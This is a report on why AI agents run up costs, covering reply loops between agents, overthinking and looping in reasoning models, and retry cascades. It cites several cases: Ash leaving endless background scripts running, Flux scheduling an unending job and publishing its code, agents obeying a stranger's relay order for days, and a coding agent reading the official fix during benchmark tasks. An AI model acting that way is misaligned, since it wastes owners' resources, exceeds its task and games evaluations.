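| Average replies per message (g) | Expected messages in total |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 100 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 |

If every message gets exactly one reply, as with Ann and Ben, the exchange never ends. If messages get one reply on average, but some get none and others get several, the exchange will eventually die out by chance, though the expected number of messages is infinite.

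If g, the average number of replies each message triggers, is above 1, an exchange can grow without limit, but it can also die out. Suppose each message has a 60% chance of triggering two replies and a 40% chance of triggering none, so that g is 1.2. Two out of three exchanges still die out. The rest keep growing, and the 20th round has about 38 messages on average across all exchanges, including those that died out.

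The mail rules work by reducing g. When both programs use the mark, an automatic message gets no reply, so g is 0 after the first answer. The seven-day rule allows one reply and then sets g to 0 for that sender.

With language-model agents, the growing history again makes the cost rise faster than the number of messages. Suppose that each message gets one reply with probability g and otherwise none, and that every message adds d tokens to the history. Over the whole exchange, the agents can expect to reread this many tokens of earlier messages:

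d · g/(1 − g)²

That is 90d when g = 0.9 and 9,900d when g = 0.99. The second conversation is ten times as long on average but involves 110 times as much rereading. A small increase in two agents' tendency to reply can therefore be expensive, and a developer who watches only a few short conversations might not notice the difference.

### The $23 million book about flies

A 2011 case shows the same mathematics with prices instead of messages. Eisen (2011), in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how his laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print biology book. Two sellers on Amazon had new copies, and the cheaper copy cost $1,730,045.91.

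Eisen watched the prices and found that once a day, a seller called profnath set its price to 0.9983 times that of its competitor, bordeebook. Some hours later, bordeebook set its price to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Each round therefore multiplied the prices by 0.9983 × 1.270589, or about 1.268, so they doubled roughly every three days.

Starting from the lower price that Eisen first saw, the two factors give:

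| | profnath | bordeebook |
|---|---|---|
| First observation | $1,730,046 | $2,198,177 |
| One round later | $2,194,440 | $2,788,232 |
| Two rounds later | $2,783,492 | $3,536,674 |

Eisen recorded a price of $3,536,675.57 for bordeebook, less than two dollars from the last figure in the table. Eight more rounds bring the price to the $23,698,655.93 in his title. If profnath's price started near $106, the factors suggest that the sellers failed to notice for about 41 rounds, or nearly six weeks, as it rose to $1.73 million.

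Each seller's rule made some sense by itself. The first factor kept profnath slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guessed that bordeebook didn't own the book and planned to buy profnath's copy and resell it at a profit if anyone ordered one. The prices rose because the product of the two factors was above 1, and neither program had a maximum price. With profnath undercutting by 0.17%, any markup above about 0.17% would eventually have had the same result.

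On April 19, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, which ended the spiral even though bordeebook's rule had not changed. Bordeebook's price soon fell to $134.97, still about 1.27 times profnath's.

### Four attempts to make two agents loop

*Agents of Chaos* describes the best-documented attempt to create such a loop between language-model agents, which began with a false alarm. Two agents, Ash and Flux, were replying to each other on Discord, and their owner panicked and shut Flux down. A user had in fact been prompting them every few messages to keep them writing. If g had been 0.75, for example, each exchange would have ended after about four messages, and the user would have started another. Anyone who saw only the steady stream of messages could easily have mistaken this for a loop.

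The researchers then tried to produce a real loop. Both agents ran on OpenClaw with Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and could run commands on their own virtual machines. In all four attempts, the instructions came through Discord from someone who wasn't the agents' owner.

In the first attempt, this person asked Ash to check its files for recent changes and keep checking until nothing had changed. Ash found one changed file, waited about three minutes with increasingly long gaps between checks, and stopped after reporting that the files were stable.

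The next request could have trapped Ash in a loop. Ash had to write the time of its latest check into a file and then watch the same file for signs that it was out of date, so every check would change the file being checked. Rather than repeat the checks itself, Ash started two background scripts with no stopping condition, one to update the file and one to monitor it, and reported that the setup was complete. When the user asked what would happen with ten files, Ash correctly said that this would waste resources and create processes that would be hard to stop. It still left the two scripts running and offered to build a version that could handle more files.

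These scripts may have used no tokens, since an ordinary script can update a file without calling a model. They would still keep using the owner's machine indefinitely, and an owner who checked only the model bill would probably never find them.

For the third attempt, the user asked Ash to contact Flux and compare notes on recent projects. Flux mistook its own Discord posts for messages from a second copy of itself and began publishing its source code so the two copies could compare code. Ash correctly diagnosed the confusion in writing but took no action. After about six minutes, Flux realized its mistake and ended the conversation. A harness could prevent this error by leaving out messages with the agent's own user ID or labelling them as its own.

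The fourth attempt succeeded. The user told both agents to act as relays, each answering the other's messages with its thoughts and a follow-up question. The opening question was about how agents coordinate. The exchange lasted at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. The agents designed a coordination protocol and wrote it up as a skill, a set of reusable instructions. Flux also created a scheduled job, with no end date, to check for new messages from Ash.

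Using 60,000 tokens over nine days costs very little. Even at $100 per million tokens, far above the $4 Anthropic charges for input on Opus 5.5, the total would be $6. In the 200-step example used earlier, the input to a single call reaches 60,000 tokens by step 26.

The true cost may have been higher, because the paper doesn't explain how the researchers counted tokens. OpenClaw adds several instruction files to the context on every turn. If those came to 10,000 tokens, six calls would account for all 60,000, so the figure may cover only the text of the messages. If the agents wrote 300 messages of 200 tokens each, and each call included 10,000 tokens of instructions plus the conversation so far, the total would be about 12 million input tokens, or $48 on Opus 5.5 at full price.

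The slow pace mattered more than the number of days. Three hundred messages in nine days is one every 43 minutes. At the speed of Ann and Ben's mail programs, the same 300 messages would take 50 minutes, and the cost would keep growing until someone stopped the conversation.

The result is weak evidence that agents fall into loops by themselves, since the user had told both agents to answer every message and ask another question, which sets g to 1. It does show that a stranger can give two agents such an instruction, and that they can follow it for more than a week without questioning whether it should end.

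Some of the paper's broader claims about this test conflict with the details it reports. It concludes that all the attempts used a disproportionate amount of computing resources, but the first ended properly after a few minutes. It also describes the relay in one place as still using tokens at the time of writing, and in another as already ended by the owner. Elsewhere it reports that these agents rarely kept working on their own and usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to act autonomously. This may be partly because scheduled jobs often failed to run during the study.

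### Shop agents that talked through the night

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), an experiment in which agents ran small shops in the company's offices, led to unintended looping. A version of Claude called Claudius handled the stock and the customers. Anthropic and its partner Andon Labs later added a second agent, Seymour Cash, as chief executive, and gave the two agents a Slack channel for discussing business strategy.

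Staff sometimes arrived in the morning to find that the agents had chatted all night and drifted from business to "eternal transcendence". In one excerpt, an agent named Seymour Cash announces an "ultimate final achievement". Another agent, Claudius, praises it, promises an "ultimate final response and conclusion", and repeats the same achievement as a list of statistics.

The word "final" appears repeatedly without ending the conversation. Announcing the end requires another message, and if the harness delivers every message to the other agent, that agent has something new to answer. A person would probably recognise that the business was finished and not reply. The two agents used the same underlying model, so if one tended to answer a farewell, the other probably did too.

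The agents mention a period of 12 hours and 47 minutes in their messages, but this is their own figure and may describe their business results instead of the chat. Anthropic doesn't report the number of messages or what the conversations cost, but it does say that more aggressive prompting eventually solved the problem. The new prompts presumably lowered g, but they didn't set a hard limit.

Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes exaggerated language from many of the models behind the company's vending-machine agents. It seemed to grow as agents exchanged messages with each other or reread their own. In extreme cases, the agents treated ordinary problems as emergencies and stopped using their tools efficiently. During one refund delay, an agent acting as chief executive filled its reasoning with talk of a nuclear payment apocalypse and created many practically meaningless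 notes and tasks.

Like the book prices, the language escalates if each message is slightly more emphatic than the one before and nothing moderates the tone, even when both agents are only matching each other. Andon Labs gives examples but no measurements, so we don't know how quickly this happens or in what share of conversations.

Andon Labs also found that messages between agents were consistently longer and less professional than messages to customers. In one exchange about a customer's suggestion to sell gym memberships, an operations agent promised a proposal within two hours, and the chief-executive agent replied with enthusiastic praise but no new decision. Such a reply uses tokens both when one agent writes it and when the other reads it.

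These two accounts shouldn't count as fully independent evidence. Andon Labs worked on Project Vend, and its report describes a deployment closely resembling Anthropic's, with a chief executive agent above two others. The models were from 2025, mostly Claude Sonnet 4 in the examples, so the tendency to talk all night may be weaker in current models.

Projects with many different users would give better evidence of how often agents get stuck in conversation. *Agents of Chaos* cites a 2025 study by the Berkeley researchers behind MAST, who found circular exchanges across seven multi-agent frameworks. The $47,000 story would be another example, but it is poorly supported.

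### Why the mail rules don't fit agents

An out-of-office program can wait a week before replying to the same sender again, because a second notice would add nothing to the first. Agents often need to answer the same partner many times in an hour, so that limit would block replies they need to send. A rule against repeating "the same response" wouldn't stop a loop either, because a language model can phrase every reply differently. Claudius and Seymour Cash, for example, could have congratulated each other for months without sending the same message twice.

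Banning agents from answering automatic messages would end the loops, but it would also end useful cooperation between agents. Moore faced a milder version of this problem with service responders, his term for programs that people email to get an automatic answer, such as a calendar that accepts bookings. The seven-day rule doesn't apply to these. If such a program asks for replies that will go to another automatic system, Moore requires it to prevent loops but doesn't specify how. Two cooperating agents are in much the same position, so their developers also have to work out a method themselves.

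Courtesy helps keep these exchanges going because chat models are trained to give helpful answers to whatever they receive, including a thank-you message or a question at the end of a reply. The harness therefore needs a way to end a turn without sending anything. OpenClaw has one for its scheduled check-ins, which wake an agent every 30 minutes by default. If nothing needs attention, the model writes HEARTBEAT_OK, and OpenClaw discards the message. The same arrangement could work between agents. Deciding not to reply would still require a model call, but if the model used this option, the other agent would receive nothing and the exchange would stop.

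Marks are also less reliable outside email. Moore's standard explicitly excludes instant messaging, and many agents communicate through chat services. Discord labels bot accounts, so a program could ignore all other bots, but that would have prevented Ash and Flux from working together. An agent that posts through a person's account wouldn't have the label. Even in email, an agent that uses an ordinary mailbox may omit the Auto-Submitted line. If the line is included, the receiving agent still won't see it if its harness passes only the message text to the model.

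Protocols designed for agents could include this information from the start. Google introduced the Agent2Agent protocol in 2025 so that agents from different developers could exchange requests. In its 2025 versions, each message had a role, either "user" for the side making a request or "agent" for the side answering it. The role didn't indicate whether a person was involved, because an agent that asked another agent for help also had the role "user". Those versions defined no hop count. They treated a completed or failed task as closed, so further work required a new task, but this rule didn't prevent two agents from opening one task after another.

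Developers could add a count themselves. The harness would label each message with the number of automatic messages sent since a person last wrote. Each reply would add one to the count, and the harness would refuse to send anything above a limit. With a limit of 20, the relay between Ash and Flux would have stopped after 20 messages instead of running for nine days. Amazon's cloud service uses a similar count to stop programs that keep triggering each other.

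Unlike the "Received" lines in email, this number must carry over from each message to its reply, so every harness in the exchange must copy it correctly. A scheduled job could also start a new conversation with the count back at zero, and Flux had set up a job that might have done that. A safer complement is a cap on how many messages an agent may send to the same partner in a day. Like the seven-day rule for email, it works even if the other side follows no rules. The cap is hard to set, because two agents doing useful work might need several hundred messages, while Claudius and Seymour Cash probably needed very few.

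## Reasoning models that think too long

Runaway token use can happen within a single call, even if the model never requests a tool. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer. Providers normally bill these reasoning tokens as output, which costs more per token than input, and the customer often can't read them. Zeng, Lu and colleagues (2026) found in *How Do AI Agents Waste Your Money?* that Moonshot's Kimi K3 showed its full reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro showed a summary and the Claude models showed none.

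The model generates one token at a time and stops reasoning when it generates a closing marker, so the exit condition is inside the model. If the marker never comes, the call continues until it reaches an output limit. A cap on turns doesn't help, because the harness is still waiting for the current turn to finish.

The output limit keeps a single runaway call fairly cheap. Anthropic has usually charged five times as much for output as for input. At that ratio, output on Opus 5.5 would cost $20 per million tokens, and a call that hit a limit of 100,000 tokens would cost $2, possibly without returning an answer. The danger is greater if the harness retries when no answer comes back, since a hundred such attempts would cost $200.

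People use "overthinking" for at least three different problems. A model may reason at length about an easy question, repeat the same text until it reaches its token limit, or keep planning when it should be using a tool.

### Long reasoning on easy questions

In one of the first studies of overthinking, *Do NOT Think That Much for 2+3=?*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2024) asked models "what is the answer of 2 plus 3?" Reasoning models used about 20 times as many tokens as ordinary models. Alibaba's QwQ-32B-Preview reached 5 within 39 tokens, then solved the sum another 12 times, once by converting the numbers to binary, and used 901 tokens in total.

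The researchers also gave QwQ and DeepSeek-R1 three sets of school maths problems. In more than 92% of the responses that contained a correct answer, the first solution was already correct. Both models wrote more separate solutions for easy problems than for hard ones, although hard problems took more tokens overall. Extra solutions can catch a mistake in the first one, but many of them repeated an approach the model had already used, which makes them poor checks.

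Aggarwal, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *OptimalThinkingBench*, tested later models on 1,460 simple questions, such as how many centimetres there are in a one-metre steel rod. The amount of reasoning varied widely between models:

| Model | Reasoning tokens per simple question | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 154 | 97.1% |
| o3 | 235 | 97.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 706 | 99.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 1,632 | 98.3% |
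| Magistral Small | 3,303 | 95.7% |

With reasoning turned off, Sonnet 4 scored 97.4% and Qwen3-235B scored 96.9%, so reasoning improved their scores by less than two points. The gain was small partly because the researchers kept a general question only if another model answered it correctly eight times out of eight without reasoning.

Models also keep reasoning longer than is useful on harder questions. Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, cut off six open models at many points in their reasoning and had them answer 16 times from each point. On average, 64.3% of the reasoning tokens came after the point with the highest accuracy. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (2026) found that 41% to 52% of the tokens came after the first step at which a model's trial answer matched its final one. Both figures rely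 on hindsight, since nobody knows during a run whether the answer will change again.

### What higher effort costs an agent

Many current models have an effort setting, such as low, high or max, that changes how much they reason. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026) compared these levels on eight models in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* To measure overspending, they looked only at tasks that a model solved at every level, where higher effort couldn't have improved the result. The highest level cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

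OpenAI's GPT-5.6-sol is a more typical case. On easy tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software problems, its average cost rose from $0.27 to $1.24 as effort increased. Reasoning accounted for only part of the increase. The agent also made more model calls, rising from 14.7 to 28.4 per task, which raised its input cost from $0.17 to $0.60. Some of the extra work was of doubtful value. The agent read the official fix in the project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at the second-highest level, "xhigh".

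A worked example shows how these effects combine. Suppose an agent takes 100 steps on Opus 5.5, starting with a context of 10,000 tokens and adding 2,000 tokens per step, as in the earlier examples. At low effort it also writes 500 reasoning tokens per step. At the highest effort it writes 3,300, or 6.6 times as many, which is the increase Zeng and colleagues measured per task for Kimi K3. The harness keeps the reasoning in the history, and output costs $20 per million tokens. (The table leaves out the rest of the output, which is the same in both cases.)

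| Cost of 100 steps | Low effort | Highest effort |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the reasoning | $1.00 | $6.60 |
| Input, with caching | $3.91 | $8.01 |
| Total | $4.91 | $14.61 |

If higher effort also made the agent take 180 steps instead of 100, the total would be about $34, nearly seven times the low-effort cost.

Turning reasoning off doesn't reliably save money, because the agent may take more steps to compensate. On tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every reasoning level, it averaged 21.5 calls with reasoning off and 5.4 at low effort, and it cost 4.58 times as much with reasoning off. More reasoning can also shorten a run. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 wrote the core of a technical drawing program in 65 turns at low effort and 46 at high effort, for about $7 each time. On a business software task, high effort raised the cost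 from $1.00 to $2.71. All four runs received perfect scores, so they provide little evidence about whether higher effort improves quality.

Zeng and colleagues found that raising Kimi K3's effort from Low to High increased its success rate from 69.7% to 78.4%, but going from High to Max used another 0.80 million tokens with no measurable improvement. Even so, a language model that reviewed the runs judged 66% of the reasoning at Max to be useful.

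That judgement can understate waste when a task has become impossible. When the researchers cut off network access, agents kept trying to install software they couldn't reach. They produced much more output, but the measured share of waste fell because each attempt looked reasonable by itself.

### Reasoning that goes in circles

Some models get stuck repeating the same text in their reasoning. *Wait, Wait, Wait... Why Do Reasoning Models Loop?* (Pipis, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested open models on problems from AIME, a maths competition for secondary-school students. It counted a response as looping if some sequence of 30 tokens appeared at least 20 times. Temperature controls how randomly a model chooses each token, and at zero the model always takes the most probable one.

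All the reasoning models looped at low temperatures. A 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen looped in 76% of responses, compared with 37% for a 32-billion version. Both are distilled models, meaning their developers trained them on a stronger model's output. Another distilled model, OpenThinker3-1.5B, looped in 30% of responses, while its teacher, QwQ-32B, looped in 4%. A student that had learned its teacher's behaviour perfectly would loop no more often than the teacher, so Pipis and colleagues conclude that errors in learning are a major cause of looping.

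In one example, OpenThinker3 had to pair up letters and find the probability that the last pair contained G. It kept restating that each pair was in alphabetical order. When given the same unfinished reasoning, its teacher model made substantial progress without getting stuck.

They explain this with a simple model. At some point in the reasoning, the right next step is one of n possibilities, depending on the problem. In the training data, the correct step appears with probability 1 − p, and an easy step, such as restating a fact, appears with probability p. If the student can't tell the n possibilities apart, the best it can do is to divide their probability equally:

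- easy step: p
- each difficult step: (1 − p)/n

With p = 0.3 and n = 5, the correct step appears 70% of the time in the training data, but the student assigns it a probability of only 14%. The easy step still has a probability of 30%, which makes it the most probable choice. At temperature zero, the student always takes the easy step, and if that step leads back to the same point, the student loops forever.

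The researchers trained small models on artificial path-finding puzzles with these probabilities, and the loops appeared as predicted. They also found that loops can arise when several good steps are about equally likely, because small learning errors can make the model favour the same one each time it reaches a similar point. This resembles another of their examples, in which OpenThinker3 repeatedly made the same mistake, reached a contradiction and started again.

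A higher temperature removes most of these loops because it lets the model choose less probable steps. But the correct step still has only a 14% probability, so the model may need many attempts to find it. Even at high temperatures, the students wrote much longer responses than their teacher. Pipis and colleagues therefore call a higher temperature a stopgap.

Duan, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Circular Reasoning*, built a harder test called LoopBench, with 700 tasks that tend to cause loops. The tasks include long division to hundreds of digits, logical paradoxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, and the instructions forbid skipping steps. The table shows the share of responses that looped with reasoning turned on.

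| Model | AIME 2025 | LoopBench |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 6.67% | 62.00% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | 6.67% | 50.00% |
| Qwen3-32B | 0% | 30.72% |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 3.33% | 12.28% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0% | 5.29% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0% | 4.71% |

Reasoning wasn't always the cause. Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro looped slightly more often with reasoning turned off. Many loops were repeated digits, which also occurred in models with no reasoning training. Repeated sentences were much more specific to reasoning models, appearing in 44.86% of responses from the distilled 7-billion-parameter model but only 0.76% from an ordinary Qwen model of the same size. All these models date from 2025 or earlier, and the tasks are deliberately unusual, so the rates don't show how often a current model would loop in ordinary work.

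Duan and colleagues examined what happens inside two of the open models. Before a model enters a sentence loop, where it repeats text exactly, it often restates the same idea in different words, with many sentences starting with "But" or "Wait".

The researchers link the persistence of loops to attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. Most of the weight goes to the beginning of the text and the latest tokens, a pattern they call V-shaped. Once the latest text is repetitive, most of what the model draws on favors another repetition. This fits the self-reinforcement seen in older language models, but the evidence comes mainly from comparing looping responses with normal ones. A stronger test would be to change the attention pattern during a loop and check whether the model stops repeating itself.

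The early signs do allow some warning. The researchers trained a simple classifier to recognise loops from the model's internal state, and used it to give each new sentence a score x. They then kept a running total:

Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r)

Here, r is the average score in normal reasoning, so the total rises only if scores stay unusually high. An alarm goes off when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences. Across eight models, the method caught 64% to 76% of sentence loops before they started, with an average warning of at least 1,300 tokens.

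The detector also gave false alarms on 24% to 34% of normal responses. Half of the test responses contained loops, far more than in ordinary use. If only one response in 100 looped, a detector that caught 74% of loops with a 24% false-alarm rate would correctly flag 74 out of 10,000 responses and wrongly flag 2,376, so about 97% of its alarms would be false. The detector also needs access to the model's internal state, which customers of a closed model don't have.

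Compressing a model may also cause loops. *Quantized Reasoning Models Think They Need to Think Longer* (2026) describes a small model whose parameters were stored with only three bits each to save memory. The model found the correct intermediate result, but then kept writing words such as "wait" and "but", tried other approaches and never finished. This is a particular risk for people who run compressed models on their own computers, where there may be no provider to limit the output.

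### Planning instead of acting

An agent trying to repair a program can reason about what a test would show, or it can run the test. Cuadron, Li and colleagues (2025), in *The Danger of Overthinking*, studied this choice in 19 models working on software problems from SWE-bench Verified. They defined overthinking as relying on internal reasoning when the agent should be getting information from its tools. This definition does not directly depend on how long the reasoning is.

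Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored each run from 0 to 10, without knowing whether the agent had solved the problem. It looked for three patterns:

- The agent kept making plans and did little to carry them out.
- It requested several dependent actions at once, without waiting for the result of each.
- It ended the task because it had concluded, without checking, that the work was finished or couldn't succeed.

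Four experts also scored 20 of the runs, and their scores correlated strongly with Claude's. The abstract reports 4,018 runs, but the results section reports 3,908.

Models with higher scores solved fewer problems. For reasoning models, each extra point on the scale was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower. But smaller models also tended to score higher, so some of this correlation could be because weak models both plan badly and fail more often.

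The results for OpenAI's o1 are more useful because they concern a single model. At high effort it solved 29.1% of the problems for $1,400, and at low effort it solved 21.0% for $400. The researchers then ran it several times at low effort and kept the attempt with the lowest overthinking score. With two attempts, o1 solved 27.3% for $800, and with three it solved 30.3% for $1,200. These costs are exact multiples of $400, so they exclude the cost of running the model that scored the attempts. The difference between 30.3% and 29.1% could easily be chance, but similar success at a lower price is still worthwhile.

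"Overthinking" is a misleading name for this score. In the same experiment, the low-effort version of o1 reasoned less but scored higher than the high-effort version, at 2.77 compared with 2.43. Letting o1 request tools in the structured format it was trained for had a much larger effect than changing its effort level, lowering the high-effort score to 1.05 and raising success from 29.1% to 47.7%. Much of the apparent reluctance to act may therefore have come from an awkward tool interface.

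Newer models don't seem to replace action with thought in the same way. In the tests by Sun and colleagues, agents at higher effort devoted more of their work to checking results, and GPT-5.6-sol made more calls. *Don't Overthink, Don't Underthink* (2026) also found that cases of excessive reasoning involved more tool use and reached token limits more often. A current agent that overthinks may be more likely to rerun a test several times than to reason at length about its result.

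Agents can also make changes when none are needed. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) asked agents to fix bugs that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 mini correctly made no change in 61.5% of cases at low reasoning effort and 65.8% at the highest, a difference well within the margin of error. Changing the prompt helped more than increasing the effort.

### Whether longer reasoning causes errors

There is good evidence that reasoning helps on difficult problems. On the hard half of the test by Aggarwal and colleagues, reasoning raised the share of problems solved from 32.1% to 58.3% for Sonnet 4 and from 18.9% to 55.5% for Qwen3-235B. These gains are probably larger than usual, because the researchers selected types of reasoning task where a small reasoning model beat a much larger model without reasoning. But Kimi K3 also improved from Low to High effort on more varied tasks.

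Other studies find that long responses are more often wrong. *Thoughts Are All Over the Place* (2025) reports that early reasoning models used more tokens and switched ideas more often in incorrect answers to hard maths problems than in correct ones. It interprets this as too little thinking, because the models abandoned promising approaches before working them out.

Wrong answers may also be longer because models reason more on hard problems and get more of them wrong. Suppose a model answers easy problems correctly 95% of the time using 1,000 tokens, and hard ones 50% of the time using 10,000. Its long answers are wrong ten times as often as its short ones, yet the extra reasoning could be the only reason it solves any hard problems. Comparing the lengths of right and wrong answers therefore can't show whether longer reasoning causes errors.

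A better test compares different amounts of reasoning on the same problem. Guan and colleagues did this by cutting the reasoning off at different points. Most later steps left accuracy unchanged, but when accuracy changed late, losses became more common relative to gains. Full reasoning was 9.03 percentage points less accurate than stopping at the best point.

That figure probably overstates the harm, because it compares the end of the reasoning with the best of many noisy measurements. If a model's true accuracy were 50% at each of 30 points in its reasoning, and each measurement used 16 answers, the highest result would average about 75%. Accuracy would appear to drop by about 25 percentage points even though it never changed. Noise may help explain why the drop was only 1.83 percentage points on MATH500, where reasoning models often score above 90%, but 16.98 on the harder science questions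 of GPQA.

*Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) found that longer reasoning lowered accuracy on some tasks designed to test for this effect, while accuracy on standard arithmetic tests stayed high. Sun and colleagues found one apparent loss in ordinary use, when GPT-5.6-sol solved 76 of 89 command-line tasks at high effort but 73 at xhigh. Both results came from one attempt per task, and a follow-up with four attempts found such reversals about as often as chance would predict.

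Longer reasoning therefore does harm in some tasks, but the evidence that it is generally wasteful is much stronger. Some of the best evidence that much of the text is unnecessary comes from Zeng and colleagues, who deleted restatements and padding from Kimi K3's reasoning before it chose each action. Removing 41% of the reasoning left success on SWE-bench Verified almost unchanged, at 89.5% compared with 89.0%. Removing all of it lowered success to 73.0%. On a more general set of tool-use tasks, removing 46% lowered success from 65.0% to 62.3%. The method doesn't save money on output, because the model has already written the text that is deleted.

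### Shortening the reasoning

Effort settings are the easiest control for most customers, but lowering them can reduce the number of correct answers, as it did when Kimi K3 went from High to Low. Sun and colleagues tested starting at the lowest effort and retrying at the highest only if the first attempt failed. This solved at least as many tasks as always using the highest effort, with median savings of 25.3% on AIME, 41.5% on GPQA and 15.5% on a version of SWE-Bench Pro without access to the official fixes. On command-line tasks, it improved success for all eight models but cost more for four.

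This comparison favours the compromise because it allows a second attempt and uses the benchmark's own grader to decide when one is needed. A developer whose project has thorough tests might get similar results, but a research report may have no reliable check. An alternative, letting the model choose its effort from the task description, was not consistently better than choosing at random.

A thinking budget is a hard cap on the reasoning tokens in one call. When a model such as Qwen3 reaches the cap, the software interrupts its reasoning and the model has to answer from the reasoning it has done so far. This stops circular reasoning whatever the cause. How much accuracy is lost depends on how many problems need more reasoning than the cap allows. The budget doesn't limit the number of calls, so an agent can still respond to a small budget by taking more steps.

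Developers of models can discourage long reasoning during training by subtracting a penalty from the reward. In a simple version, a response of L tokens earns:

reward = (1 if correct, otherwise 0) − λL

If λ is 0.01 per thousand tokens, another 10,000 tokens are worth writing only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. A larger λ shortens responses but trains the model to stop before solving more of the hard problems. Sun and colleagues say that the developers of several models use such rewards to create effort levels, but note that this training doesn't guarantee that a higher level will do better on any particular task.

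Chen, Xu and colleagues instead trained QwQ to prefer its own shorter correct responses to longer ones, which cut the tokens it used on MATH500 by 48.6% while maintaining accuracy. Aggarwal and colleagues tried several ways to make models reason only when necessary, but gains on easy questions often came with losses on hard ones, or the reverse.

Early stopping is meant to end the reasoning once the answer has settled. For example, the software can prompt the model for a trial answer at intervals and stop when several in a row agree. Guan and colleagues calculated that, with perfect choices, early stopping could do at least as well as setting a separate budget for each question, which could do at least as well as deciding only whether to reason at all. This ranking follows from their definitions, because each method allows every choice that the less flexible ones allow. The existing methods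 they tested fell well short of these ideal results.

Stopping too early prevents useful corrections. In the maths tests by Chen, Xu and colleagues, up to 8% of the responses that found the right answer did so only after a wrong first solution. Stopping after the first solution would lose those answers, though it would also keep any correct ones that the model later abandoned. Waiting for several matching trial answers reduces the risk, but each trial uses tokens, and a model that keeps making the same mistake will give matching wrong answers. Customers of closed models usually can't use this method, because they can't read the reasoning or interrupt it at a chosen point to ask for an answer.

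## Retries, rate limits and load on other services

A single tool call can also produce many requests, because several layers of software may each retry a failed request before the model receives any result. The extra requests can prolong the fault that caused them.

### How one failed request becomes many

Most network failures are brief, so software usually retries automatically. Google's *Addressing Cascading Failures*, part of the company's guidance on running large services, describes a user action that passes through browser code, a frontend server and a backend server before reaching a database. If the database is overloaded and each of the three layers makes up to four attempts, one action can produce 4 × 4 × 4 = 64 queries. Amazon's *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter* gives an example in which five layers with three attempts each multiply the load by 3⁵, or 243.

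These are worst cases, because they require every attempt to fail. If 1% of attempts fail at random, retries add only about 1% to a layer's traffic. Retries therefore look harmless in normal use, but they add the most traffic when a service is least able to handle it.

Google shows how retries can make an overload grow. A service that can handle 10,000 requests a second receives 10,100 and rejects 100. The clients retry those a second later, so 10,200 arrive and the service rejects 200, then 300, and so on. If a server crashes, its traffic moves to the remaining servers. The overload may continue even after new requests fall to 9,000 a second, because the servers use so much capacity on requests that fail anyway.

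GitHub had a retry loop of this kind on August 17, 2026. GitHub (2026) reports that a new peak in traffic overloaded part of its network, and that slow replies then triggered a retry bug in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor. Requests to the service that issues login credentials for Copilot, GitHub's coding assistant, rose from 7,000–9,000 a second to 70,000–100,000. Most of GitHub had recovered by 16:36 UTC, but this service did not recover until 21:02. The bug was in ordinary client code, so the retries did not depend on a model's output.

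Retries can also hide a fault until it becomes serious. When GitHub's search servers had connection problems in August 2025, retries masked them at first, according to GitHub (2025). Then the queued retries overwhelmed the load balancers, and up to 75% of searches failed.

### The agent as another layer

When the client library (the code that sends requests to a particular service) stops retrying, the harness returns the error to the model as text, and the model can request the call again. Ten such requests on top of Google's three layers could send the database 640 queries. Each of the ten requests also requires another model call.

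A retry library normally repeats the same request, but a model can reword it. If a lookup for "Acme Ltd" fails because the service is overloaded, the agent may try "Acme Limited" and then "Acme, London". The library treats these as new requests and gives each a full set of retries. A blocker for identical calls, like the one Chen and colleagues tested, would let them all through. Rewording can help if the service has no company under the first name, but not if it is overloaded, so the agent must be able to distinguish the two failures.

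An agent can lock itself out by retrying. The blog tianpan.co (2026) describes an agent whose retries count against the same rate limit that blocked it, so it can use up the user's whole allowance without completing any work.

Repeating a request may also repeat its effect. If an agent orders a refund and the call times out, the service may never have received the request, or it may have made the refund and failed to reply. A common safeguard is an idempotency key, a label that the client attaches to the request. The service acts only once for each key, so the client can safely resend the request with the same key. But if the agent uses a different key for its second attempt, the customer may get two refunds.

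*RetryBench* (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026) tested how models choose a key after a timeout, using four artificial software tasks. GPT-5.6 Luna reused the valid key in 39 of 40 decisions when the context labelled an extra key "Alternative key string", but in only 10 of 40 when the label was "Candidate recovery key". Other wordings produced a similar gap. Two other models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Terra, reused the valid key every time. It seems safer for the harness to store the key and attach it, because the result then doesn't depend on the wording of a tool description.

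Another safeguard is to check whether an action has already happened before retrying it. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) added this check between agents and their tools, which significantly reduced duplicate effects in every setting tested. A high success rate can hide such duplicates. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (2026) points out that earlier studies of tool failures measured whether agents completed their tasks, but not whether a failed write had actually taken effect.

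### Limiting retries

The standard remedies are much older than language-model agents and start with separating permanent errors from temporary ones. Web services answer each request with a numeric code. Codes in the 400s normally indicate a problem with the request, and codes in the 500s a problem with the server. Google advises clients never to retry permanent errors or malformed requests. The main exception in the 400s is 429, "too many requests", because the same request may succeed later. The sample code in Amazon's *Retry with backoff pattern* retries only after a 429 or a gateway timeout. Amazon warns that the distinction can be unclear, since a request may fail at one moment and succeed once new data has spread through the system.

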